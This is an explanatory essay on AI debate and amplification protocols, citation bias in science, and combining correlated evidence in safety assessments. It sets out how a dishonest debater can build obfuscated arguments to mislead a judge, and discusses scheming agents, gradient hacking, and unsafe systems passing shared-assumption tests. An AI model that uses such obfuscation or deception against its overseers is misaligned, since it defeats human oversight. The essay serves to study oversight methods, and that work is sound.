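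Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team used substitutes. In one version, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered the question. In another, the debaters replayed the debate when an answer came as a surprise. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems with exponentially long solutions. Irving and colleagues had earlier found that commitment helped the honest side in a simple game, in which two programs argued over a handwritten digit by revealing six of its pixels to a classifier. The honest program won 74% of the time when the dishonest program did not have to name its digit in advance, and 89% when it did.

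Dishonest debaters also misled judges without making any false claims, by breaking the problem down so that individually true statements pointed to the wrong answer. The drug panel shows how this could happen. Some patients left because the drug made them ill, and among those who stayed, fewer relapsed on the drug than on the placebo. Both statements are true, so Bob loses if the rules oblige him to dispute one of them.

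The remedy was to add another question to every round: which answer is better, given everything both sides have just said? In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call a dispute over this question a meta-debate. Bob can now accept both findings about the drug and argue that they don't support the panel's conclusion, because the missing patients could change the result. The added question serves the same purpose as the claim about implication in a strict decomposition, except that an opponent has an incentive to examine it.

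### Flaws that nobody can find

These remedies help an opponent who knows where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument that both sides know is wrong but in which neither can locate the error. Such obfuscated arguments were possible, as far as they could tell, for every physics question they were studying, and Barnes and Christiano had no fix for the problem.

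Their recipe starts with an answer to defend. The debater looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough that, if it is false, assuming it would help prove the answer. The debater then asserts that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends each assertion in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough useful falsehoods to prove almost anything. The debater never needs to know which assertions are false.

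A version in formal logic shows why the flaw is so hard to find. Let *G* be a false claim, and let *B* be some statement with an even chance of being true. Alice replaces *G* with two claims:

1. *B* implies *G*.
2. If *B* implies *G*, then *G*.

An "if–then" statement is false in logic only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if *B* is true, the first claim is false and the second is true, and if *B* is false, it is the other way round. Exactly one claim is false, and Bob can't tell which without finding out whether *B* is true. Alice then splits both claims again, using new statements in place of *B*. Splitting a true claim gives two true claims, so there is still only one false claim. After 13 rounds, that claim is hidden among 8,192.

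Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography, in which two debaters argue over whether RSA-2048, a number designed to be hard to factor, has any prime factors smaller than itself. A quick test shows that it does without revealing what they are, so the honest debater presents the test and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it, choosing *X* so that a factor seems equally likely on either side. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably identify a false one in every round could factor the number.

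Debate is attractive because it lets a judge check only a small part of an argument, but that advantage depends on the opponent knowing where the flaw is. In the tree with 10,000 end points, an opponent who knows the flaw reaches it in four choices, while one who has to guess reaches it on average once in 10,000 debates. If the judge checks 100 end points at random, the chance of finding the flaw is 1%, and an even chance requires 5,000 checks. If the judge can check most of the steps, the debaters might as well write out their arguments in full and let a checker go through them.

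Obfuscated arguments look much like honest ones, so the judge can't solve the problem by learning to recognize them. In both cases, one debater says that a long argument can be trusted, and the other says that it must contain a mistake but can't say where. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one. If the judge trusts any argument in which the opponent finds no flaw, obfuscated arguments win. But distrusting any argument that the opponent says is flawed somewhere would let a dishonest debater defeat an honest argument just by claiming it has a flaw.

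The factoring example would probably not fool a careful judge. The honest debater could explain that finding factors is hard but checking the proof of a test is not, so an opponent's failure to find a mistake is evidence of correctness only in the second case. The judge had no such clue in the physics arguments, partly because the honest ones were long and fragile too. Two of them had about 30 statements each with less than half of the tree written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on a single end point.

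An expert may well find an argument suspicious because it approaches the problem awkwardly. That suspicion comes from having solved many similar problems, and a layperson can't check it. Barnes told the podcast host Daniel Filan that debate is inefficient at drawing out this kind of knowledge. To confirm a model's claim that a rule of thumb worked on all its training data, the judge would have to go through the data.

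The problem doesn't affect arguments short enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or arguments robust enough to fail only if they contain many flaws. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind. Iterated amplification has the same weakness, since a tree of questions that includes some the model can't answer may look just like a good one.

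### Early replies

One alternative is to abandon the tree. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a method in which Alice writes out every step of her reasoning in a form that people can judge, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks it. Bob can search the whole text for a mistake, so Alice can't hide one. The honest side can win with not much more computation than the task itself took, even if the opponent has far more. The method works even when one wrong step would ruin the argument, as in a mathematical proof, but Alice has to write out the whole argument. For a large piece of software, that would mean explaining why every line works.

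*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers setting a trap instead. Bob multiplies two large primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. Since he knows the factors, he can catch her if she bluffs. The trap works only if Alice can't distinguish it from a real question and Bob can make one. With some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, making an example with a known solution is as hard as solving one. Alice could also say that she doesn't know, which would count against her only if Bob could show that the trap and the real question were equally hard.

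### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let Bob win without finding the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim down. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true, and Alice has to show that his numbers are wrong. A debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that the claim is true. Alice receives a small reward that is larger the more his estimate favours her answer.
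2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The rules compare Bob's original probability with the one that his new numbers imply for the same claim. If the new figure differs in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference and Bob loses it. If it differs in the other direction, she pays.
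5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and they repeat the process with Bob's probability for that one.
6. In the last round, the human judge's verdict takes the place of Bob's new numbers.

Suppose the claim is true and Alice is honest, but Bob gives it a 10% probability. Alice says this is too low. If Bob then gives accurate probabilities for the subclaims, they imply that the claim is almost certainly true, which contradicts his 10%. If he keeps lying, Alice pursues the subclaim on which he is furthest from the truth, until he gives in or the judge overrules him. The stakes rise each round, so Bob can't gain by delaying.

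Now suppose Alice hides one false end point among 10,000, in a tree with ten branches at each of four levels, and doesn't know where it is. Bob says that the top claim is false and that each of the ten subclaims is 90% likely to be true. As Alice moves down the tree, he gives the subclaims at each level a probability of 99%, then 99.9%, then 99.99%. These numbers are consistent, so she earns nothing on the way down. If she says at the bottom that 99.99% is too low, she will gain 0.0001 of a point 9,999 times in 10,000 and lose 0.9999 the other time. Her average gain is therefore zero, even though Bob doesn't know where the flaw is either.

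The guarantee for an honest Alice depends on a condition called stability. A way of splitting a claim is stable with constant ρ if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. This must hold however the errors coincide. In the twenty-step chain, where every step has to be right, ρ is 20. If each step had an independent 5% chance of error, the chain would fail 64% of the time, but if exactly one step failed on each occasion, the same error rate would make the chain fail every time.

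A claim that rests on a majority of studies can be much more stable. If 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, ten of those 40 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. Ten is a quarter of 40, so ρ is 4.

Without stability, Bob can get away with denying a true claim. If the claim needs all ten of its subclaims, he can call it false and give each subclaim 90%, as he did when Alice was hiding a flaw. He can then continue with 99%, 99.9% and 99.99%. When the judge confirms the last statement, Alice gains 0.0001 of a point, compared with an average of zero when she is lying. It would take thousands of debates to tell whether she is honest or lying.

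This leaves much of the practical problem unsolved. Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to separate honest arguments from obfuscated ones when both are long and fragile. Prover-estimator debate rejects both. That is a safer mistake than accepting both, but a true claim loses if its defender can find only fragile arguments for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that debaters could submit machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and keep debate for the empirical parts. No one knows how many of the remaining questions have stable arguments. The drug panel's question might not have one, since the panel's conclusion rests on one trial and could change with a few dozen missing patients.

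The theorem also falls short of a usable training method. It proves that a good enough Bob exists, but the procedure for constructing him requires the true answers, so nobody could run it. The bound on the computation he needs includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each step. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so any particular debate can still reach the wrong result. An earlier version of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong, and a July 2026 revision corrected the error.

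### Making fragile arguments lose

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer protocol that drops the probabilities and applies to every question individually. Everyone agrees beforehand on how subclaims combine, for instance by majority. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using odds calculated from the combining rule, and the debate moves to it.

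Suppose Alice says that 40 of 60 papers support her claim, and the claim is false. At least ten of the 40 must then fail to support it, so a random pick from the 40 finds one of them at least a quarter of the time. If she relies on 50 papers out of 99, a single bad one is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob's chance may be only one in 50. The sensitivity that Bob measures turns out to be the same ρ as in prover-estimator debate. Over *d* levels, he reaches a false end point with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, so catching Alice takes on the order of ρᵈ debates. For four levels with the same rule at each, the figures are:

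| What each claim rests on | ρ | Debates needed, roughly | End points in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten subclaims that must all be true | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| A majority of 60 papers, with 40 in favour | 4 | 256 | 12,960,000 |
| A majority of 99 papers, with 50 in favour | 50 | 6,250,000 | 96,059,601 |

If every subclaim has to be true, random sampling saves nothing on the ten-branch tree. The original form of debate would need only one path through the same tree, provided the opponent can find the flaw. When 40 of 60 papers are in favour, the tree is over a thousand times larger, but the search is about 40 times shorter.

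Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better under their assumptions. If every end point is a separate question and the protocol can use the human judge only to answer questions, any reliable method needs on the order of ρᵈ questions. This holds for each argument individually, so the number of questions needed depends on how robust an argument Alice can find for the particular question.

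Honesty is the best strategy for each side here, whatever the other does. This should make training easier than in prover-estimator debate, where Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. But Bob's role has shrunk from that of an expert who leads the judge to the weakest step to that of an inspector who checks steps at random and doesn't need to know whether any of them is true. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could beat their limit by using Bob's knowledge of the subject.

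The method also relies on the agreed rule for combining subclaims. A faulty trial is easier to catch when several papers share it, because random checks are more likely to hit one of them. But if the trial is sound and three papers count the same patients, each paper passes its check, and the mistake is in a rule that counts them as three separate votes.

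## The case that persuasive claims outlast accurate ones

In a debate, the judge hears an objection as soon as the opponent makes it. Outside debates, most later readers will learn of an objection, such as a published result that undermines a popular claim, only if other people repeat it. Even if everyone is honest, claims that are striking or easy to build on will become common, whether or not they are true, if people prefer to repeat them.

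In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a lecture on how bias affects research, the speaker admits to an example of her own bias. In talks on the genetics of children's language disorders, she often cited three twin studies that had all found a strong genetic effect. A fourth study, from 2005, found very different results. She knew about it and had even collaborated with its authors, but she left it out of her talks for a year or two and noticed only when she checked the literature for a review. She explains that she had formed a clear view and had trouble remembering results that didn't fit it.

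### How a claim about muscle disease became established

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Steven Greenberg (2009) studied how many researchers came to believe a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. They believed that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it damages the fibres. Greenberg did not test whether this was true.

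Greenberg searched PubMed, an index of medical literature, and found 766 papers that might mention the claim. Of these, 242 made statements about β amyloid or the molecules it comes from in this disease. He collected those statements and the 675 citations attached to them, and classified each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. He also noted which papers reported experiments on patients' muscle and which were reviews or studies of animals and cells. A colleague checked 17% of the papers, including all those with experimental data. Greenberg then built a network in which each paper is a point and each citation is a link.

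Only ten papers in the network contained experimental data that bore directly on the claim. Four supported it, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of these came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the rest, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Two others came from the same laboratory as the supportive papers. They reported two of the molecules in regenerating muscle in every other muscle disease the laboratory examined.

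Greenberg used the term citation bias for the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to this experimental work, or about 50 each, while the six critical papers received 6%, or about two each. Researchers at the laboratory that produced both kinds of result never cited one of their own critical papers again, though they made 104 citations to other experimental papers on β amyloid.

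Greenberg uses "amplification" to mean growth in a claim's apparent support without new data. It happens when authors support a claim by citing a review, or some other paper that reports no experiment on the question. Suppose a review cites four experiments and 50 later papers cite the review. Those 50 citations create 200 new chains leading back to the experiments, but the evidence is still four experiments. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations in Greenberg's network grew sevenfold, while the number of supportive chains grew 777-fold to 220,553. One review lay on 63% of all chains, and four reviews by one research group lay on 95%. Only 28 chains were critical.

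These totals are weaker evidence of distortion than they seem, because chains multiply in the same way around a widely cited true claim. The uneven split of citations between the ten experimental papers is better evidence.

The third distortion is invention, which includes turning a hypothesis into a fact by citing it. Some researchers had suggested that deposits of β amyloid "may represent early changes" in the disease. Later authors cited them when stating as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg found 37 citations supporting this claim, nine of which led to papers that did not address timing. Invention also includes misreporting what a source found. One group had detected no β amyloid or precursor protein in three of five patients, and only in a few fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this as confirmation, and within ten years those three citations were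 part of 7,848 supportive chains.

Most of these quotation errors, like the overgeneralization of the drug trial, involve a lost qualifier. They also affected what research was done next. Greenberg obtained nine successful grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health and found citation bias or invention in eight. In one, the applicants justified their focus on β amyloid by stating as fact that it accumulates early.

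Greenberg also tried to measure how much the bias mattered. He identified "authorities" from the pattern of links between papers, much as search engines rank web pages. In the real network, the ten most authoritative papers all endorsed the claim. When he simulated a network in which authors who supported the claim also acknowledged the critical findings available at the time, five of the six neglected papers became authorities. This method measures links, not what neurologists privately thought, and it covers one claim that Greenberg picked himself. It shows how a weakly supported claim can come to look established, but not how often that happens.

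### Why sensible people copy one another

Greenberg suggested that the belief may have been an information cascade, in which people follow the prevailing view instead of their own evidence. A cascade can start even if everyone reasons well.

Suppose researchers decide one after another whether a drug works, and both answers are initially equally likely. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Each can see what earlier researchers decided, but not the evidence they had. The first researcher follows her own evidence. If the second researcher's evidence agrees with her decision, he makes the same one. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin.

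If the first two made the same decision, the third should copy them even when her own evidence points the other way, because their two decisions together outweigh it. Her decision then reveals nothing about her evidence, so the fourth researcher is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after that. If the first two disagreed, their decisions cancel out and the third starts afresh. The possibilities after two decisions are:

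- Both are right, with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 2) = 0.595.
- Both are wrong, with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 2) = 0.195.
- They disagree, with probability 0.21, and the process starts again.

The probability that a cascade ends in the wrong answer is therefore 0.195 ÷ (0.595 + 0.195), or about 25%. If people break ties by trusting their own evidence instead of tossing a coin, the probability falls to about 16%.

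A researcher who ignored everybody else would be wrong 30% of the time. In the coin-toss version, a thousand researchers in a cascade do only slightly better. They do worse than a majority vote among three researchers who can't see each other's decisions, which would be wrong about 22% of the time, or 8% with eleven researchers. The cascade wastes nearly all the evidence because people pass on their conclusions without their reasons or confidence.

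In theory, a wrong cascade is easy to break. However many people have joined, an observer who understood the process would be only about 75% sure that they were right, so one contrary finding that everyone could see would be enough to make people start using their own evidence again. But in the myositis literature, six papers with contrary findings had been in print for about 12 years and had changed very little. Greenberg thought that many authors simply didn't know about them, since no review article mentioned them. The researchers who got negative results had little more to say about them, so they rarely brought them up again. He also noted that joining a cascade can help a career, because journals prefer positive results and funders want a hypothesis grounded in the published literature. The simple model leaves out these pressures and the possibility that people don't notice public evidence.

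### Findings that fail to replicate

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, looked for a similar pattern in 80 papers from three large projects that repeated published experiments in psychology, economics and the general journals *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, papers whose findings failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those whose findings replicated. The difference was about 16 citations a year, and it did not shrink noticeably after the failures became public. Only 12% of the later citations to a failed finding acknowledged the failure.

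Before the replications, specialists bet on the results and were good at predicting which findings would fail. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy wondered why journals had published findings that experts doubted. They suggested that reviewers may accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, but they could not test this.

Their own result became more striking as others passed it on. They wrote that papers that replicate are "cited 153 times less", meaning 153 fewer citations. UC San Diego's press release, *A New Replication Crisis*, kept this ambiguous wording. The magazine Horizons, in *Non-replicable work is gaining more citations*, then reported that papers that failed to replicate were cited "over 150 times more often". If a paper that replicated had 100 citations, one that failed would have about 253 according to the original finding, but more than 15,000 according to the magazine.

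The blog post *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), named after the paper, points out the confusion over the number. It also includes a more serious objection from a reader, Carol Ting, that one failed replication doesn't make a finding false. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) repeated work from 164 papers and found success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on which of 13 standards was used to judge the results. When Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used the size of the replicated effect instead of pass or fail, the link with citations was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance.

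Other samples don't show the same gap. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that the difference is small and not significant in the psychology project alone. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, analysed 190 replications and found that citation counts did not predict replication success. Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, also found no relationship between citations and replicability, although findings that drew more media attention were more likely to fail to replicate. The gap was reversed in systems biology, where papers from 2013 to 2020 with reproducible models had 3.4 more citations on average than those without (*Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations*).

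True findings often have no clear advantage over false ones in attracting citations, though it seems too strong to say that false findings attract more. This is a problem for anyone who treats a long list of citations as a sign of reliability, and it means that other qualities, such as surprise, may decide which findings spread.

Some evidence also suggests that corrections work, but slowly. In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) followed 228 papers before and after a failed replication. They estimated that citations fell by 14% on average, from about 24 a year to 21, and that the decline grew over time. They did not control which papers were replicated, so something else may have caused part of the fall. In *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer studied critical comments that the *American Economic Review*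 published between 2010 and 2020. They found that the comments had no effect on the original papers' citations, even when they identified substantial problems.

### Would the same thing happen in HCH?

In 2022, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that HCH, the endless tree of people consulting copies of themselves, would select for persuasive answers too. He imagined someone far down the tree who ignores the question and instead argues that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is compelling, the next person up passes it on, and so does the next. In a very large tree this will happen many times, and the most compelling messages will compete with one another on the way up. The message that reaches the top may get there because it is extremely good at getting people to pass it on, and this can happen even when everyone involved is honestly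 doing their best.

The size of the tree matters because a larger tree contains more candidates. Suppose that each person asks two others and passes up whichever reply is more convincing, and that one in a thousand of the replies at the bottom is wrong but irresistible. The chance that a wrong reply reaches the top depends on the number of levels:

| Levels | Replies at the bottom | Chance that a wrong reply wins | The same, if a test first removes 90% of wrong replies |
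|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 64% | 10% |
| 15 | 32,768 | Almost 100% | 96% |

If a thousand copies answered the same question and then voted, a reply that only one of them gave would lose. It can win here because each person picks the most convincing reply instead of the most common one. Unlike the copies, scientists also differ in what they find convincing.

Much of Wentworth's case rested on a comparison with bureaucracies and companies, which Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, thought was weak. Dai pointed out that economists explain most of the inefficiency of organizations by assuming that their members want different things. Workers exaggerate their contributions, for instance, because they gain from the credit. The people in HCH are copies of one person who share a goal, and the tree has unlimited free labour. Dai was sceptical of HCH himself, but wanted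 to know why these advantages would not be enough to overcome the problems of real organizations.

Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people where nearly everyone did share a goal, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. He thought much of the difficulty was a lack of information. Prices, for example, let people see what something costs others, which is useful even among friends. Another participant described housemates who trusted one another completely but had spent hours each week negotiating rules during the COVID-19 pandemic. Things went much more smoothly once each of them paid the house a fee for any infection risk they took.

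Dai agreed that such information can take a lot of work to collect, but said this isn't necessarily a problem for a tree with free labour. Wentworth's best answer comes from a separate discussion of HCH, where he argued that some work can't be delegated. A person who can't tell a real expert from a convincing fake could ask a helper to decide, but would then have to know which helper to trust.

Dai's objection weakens the comparison with bureaucracies more than it weakens the argument about selection, which doesn't depend on the copies having conflicting interests. Wentworth noted that people tend to reflexively hide evidence against their own answers, and that an answer is more convincing when the evidence against it is missing. The lecturer who forgot the fourth twin study had no obvious reason to hide it, and a thousand copies of her might all have forgotten it too.

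We can't infer from the citation studies how strong the effect would be in HCH. The researchers in Greenberg's network had papers to publish and grants to win, and one research group wrote the four reviews that most of the citation chains passed through. Nobody knows how lopsided the citations would have been without those incentives. The network also grew without any overall design, whereas someone building a version of HCH could require every worker to report the best evidence against an answer, and could give the same question to several branches and compare the replies. Nobody has measured this kind of selection in a large tree of people or models, so the failure Wentworth describes is plausible but has not been observed.

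One participant in the discussion suggested that HCH is especially vulnerable because its members can rarely test their answers against the world, and asked whether letting them run experiments on many of the subquestions would help. Wentworth said this would make him much more optimistic, but he still expected people to avoid tests that might prove them wrong, or to blame a bad result on another branch of the tree.

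The table suggests the experiments would have to be frequent. A single test at the bottom that catches 90% of wrong replies helps a lot in a ten-level tree, but adding five more levels almost cancels the benefit. With a separate test at every level, and if the tests erred independently, a wrong reply from the bottom would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the top in any of the three trees. Repeating a test that makes the same mistake each time would add nothing.

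It also matters whether people can ignore an experiment's result. The myositis researchers had run the relevant experiments, but later authors could cite the claim without mentioning those experiments. In HCH, a designer could stop any answer from moving up until it had passed a test. That would protect answers that an experiment can check quickly, but not a forecast of how patients will fare after ten years on a new drug.

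## The case that sound findings can be combined into a wrong conclusion

An experiment or an opponent usually tests one claim at a time. A group could get every claim right and still combine them into a wrong conclusion, because the right way to combine them depends on how they are related. Anyone who passes on only the separate findings leaves out those relationships.

### Three judges and two verdicts

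List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe a court of three judges deciding a contract dispute. The law makes the defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour would breach a contract of that kind, and not otherwise. The judges think as follows:

| | Was there a valid contract? | Would the behaviour breach it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
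| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, but the majority's views are inconsistent. The defendant is found not liable if the judges vote directly on liability, but liable if they vote on each of the two premises and then apply the law to the results. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

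Taking a majority vote on each premise can even lead a group to a conclusion that every member rejects. In another of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each would agree only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each doubts a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the plan, although every premise has a two-to-one majority in its favour.

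If the court publishes only its verdict of "not liable", a reader may assume that a majority of the judges found no contract or that a majority found no breach. In fact, two of the three judges found that there was a contract, and two found that there was a breach. If the court publishes only its findings on contract and breach, a reader who knows the law will conclude that the defendant is liable, which two of the three judges deny.

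Publishing the vote counts doesn't solve the problem. If two judges accepted both premises and the third rejected both, each premise would still pass by two to one, but a majority would now find the defendant liable. A reader can't tell the two cases apart without knowing whether the judges who accepted one premise also accepted the other. Likewise, if eight of the drug panel's twelve members think the drug works and eight think its side effects are tolerable, anywhere from four to eight believe both. If only four do, a ministry that saw two clear majorities might approve a drug that the other eight members would reject.

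List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They consider methods that accept any combination of rational individual views, treat all members alike, and decide every proposition by the same rule, using only the votes on that proposition. When a group has to judge each of two propositions and also whether both are true, no such method can guarantee group judgments that are complete and consistent and include everything that follows from them.

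Groups can avoid this, but the methods have drawbacks. The court can vote only on the premises and deduce the verdict, but people often disagree about which propositions are the premises. It can let one judge settle any contradiction, which gives that judge more power than the others. It can also require a larger majority. With three propositions, a threshold of more than two-thirds rules out contradictions, but this court would decide nothing because every majority in the table is exactly two-thirds.

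Discussion sometimes helps by leaving the members with views that let them stand in a line where, for each proposition, all the supporters are on one side of all the opponents. If the number of members is odd, majority voting then gives the views of the person in the middle, which are consistent. But a group can't count on its discussions producing such an ordering.

These results concern yes-or-no judgments. Reporting probabilities avoids the contradiction but doesn't supply the missing information. Someone who is 70% sure of each of two claims could be anywhere from 40% to 70% sure that both are true, depending on how the claims are related.

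### Ten papers that share an assumption

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, raise a similar problem about using AI agents to research the safety of their successors. The paper is by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, including Geoffrey Irving, who had earlier helped to propose debate. In the plan they examine, agents and people gather evidence about the next generation of agents and combine it into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agents are not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, the new agents go into use and help to assess the generation after them.

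Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it. Reviewers may still miss mistakes in some papers, but the overall assessment can be badly overconfident even if every paper is right within its stated uncertainty. They imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent is safe, but all depend on the same theory of how agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten may fail together.

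They give no numbers for the example, but a simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose half of new systems are unsafe, and each of ten tests catches an unsafe system half the time and never rejects a safe one. Let *m* be the chance that an unsafe system passes all ten. Since safe and unsafe systems are equally common, a system that passes all ten has an *m*/(1 + *m*) chance of being unsafe. If the tests are independent, *m* is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024, and that chance is about 0.1%.

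Suppose that all ten tests rest on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, the tests detect nothing. Then *m* is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.101, and the chance that the system is unsafe is about 9%, more than 90 times the first figure.

Disclosing the doubt in every paper would not be enough to prevent the mistake. A reader who allowed for a 10% chance of a false assumption in each test, but treated these as ten separate doubts, would put the risk at about 0.25%. More tests of the same kind soon stop helping too:

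| Tests passed | Chance the system is unsafe if the tests are independent | Chance if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

A perfect record should also make people a little more suspicious of the tests. After ten passes, the chance that the assumption is false rises from 10% to about 18%, because tests that catch nothing would also produce a perfect record.

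People may well distrust research by AI agents and give each result less weight. This is sensible, but it doesn't correct for a shared assumption. A reader who treated each test as catching only 20% of unsafe systems would estimate the risk after ten passes at about 10%, which is close to the right answer. After twenty passes, the reader's estimate would fall to about 1%, but the actual risk would still be 9%.

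### Why the errors may coincide

Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of correlation. The first is the agents, which may share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training data and a reward model (the system that scores their work during training). Agents trained with the same reward model inherit its biases. The second is human reviewers, who also tend to share biases. The third is the research process, in which many papers may use the same methods, assumptions and concepts.

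Human research also suffers from shared methods and biases. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI agents because many of them may be copies of one model, and because they can produce far more papers, with more connections to trace. In most sciences, later results eventually expose a mistake, but here it might come to light only after people had put an unsafe system into use.

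Some connections between papers, such as a shared technique, are easy to see, but others don't show up when researchers compare papers two at a time. For example, there could be four equally common kinds of unsafe system and three tests. One kind passes all three tests, and each of the other three kinds passes a different single test. Each test misses half of the unsafe systems, and any two tests both miss a quarter, as they would if they were independent. But the same quarter gets past all three tests, whereas only an eighth would get past three independent tests.

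A connection between findings can also appear suddenly. Many papers might assume that a model can't manipulate its own training (gradient hacking). If the next model learned to do this, all of those papers could become unreliable at once.

### What debate and amplification leave unsolved

Debate and iterated amplification both break a hard question into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this is enough for a safety assessment, partly because some of the smaller questions will still be matters of judgment. For example, experts may disagree about how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the next agent. Both methods depend on a person being able to answer each small question clearly and correctly.

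Their other objection is about how the answers are combined. Debate in its original form treats a claim as a deductive argument, whose conclusion follows if all the parts are true. In a safety assessment, the answer to each part is a probability, and nobody can combine the probabilities correctly without knowing how they depend on one another.

In a tree of small tasks, a different worker might examine each of the ten tests and report its reliability correctly. The worker above them would see ten good results and could easily multiply the chances of error. Unless someone asked whether the tests shared an assumption, the final answer would be 0.1% instead of 9%. The drug panel failed in a similar way when nobody was responsible for the missing patients.

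A debate opponent who had read all ten papers would have a reason to point out the shared assumption, and the judge could confirm that each paper relied on it. But the judge would still have to estimate how likely the assumption was to be false, and the result depends almost entirely on that probability. If it is 1%, the risk after ten passes is about 1%, and if it is 30%, the risk is about 23%. An opponent trained on the same data as the other debater might also miss the assumption.

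Prover-estimator debate partly answers the objection because the estimator must specify how the subclaims depend on one another, which gives the prover something definite to challenge. But the prover, the estimator and the human judge may all still lack an accurate estimate of how likely the shared assumption is to be false.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition is still useful if people can judge the parts more accurately than the whole. They consider it an open question how far this is true of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. In the ten-test example, making the parts easier to judge would not be enough, because the workers already judge each test correctly. Adding the question about shared assumptions to the tree would help if someone could answer it.

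The case against these methods is theoretical, and Bowkis and colleagues report no experiment in which a debate or a tree of tasks failed for this reason. They propose testing whether agents can predict sets of correlated events well, and whether new oversight methods help non-experts combine correlated evidence.

### Recording what the evidence shares

Safety engineers can already represent shared assumptions in a Bayesian belief network, a diagram in which each point is a claim or piece of evidence and arrows show which points directly affect others. For the ten tests, the network would have one point for whether the system is safe, one for the shared assumption and one for each result. Arrows would run from the first two points to every result.

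The network also makes the problem more manageable because it requires only 42 probabilities, whereas describing every possible relationship among those twelve yes-or-no facts would take 4,095. Safety and the assumption require one each, and each of the ten tests requires four, to cover the combinations of a safe or unsafe system and a true or false assumption. However, somebody has to think of the assumption before adding it to the network, and Bowkis and colleagues expect some of the connections to be unknown.

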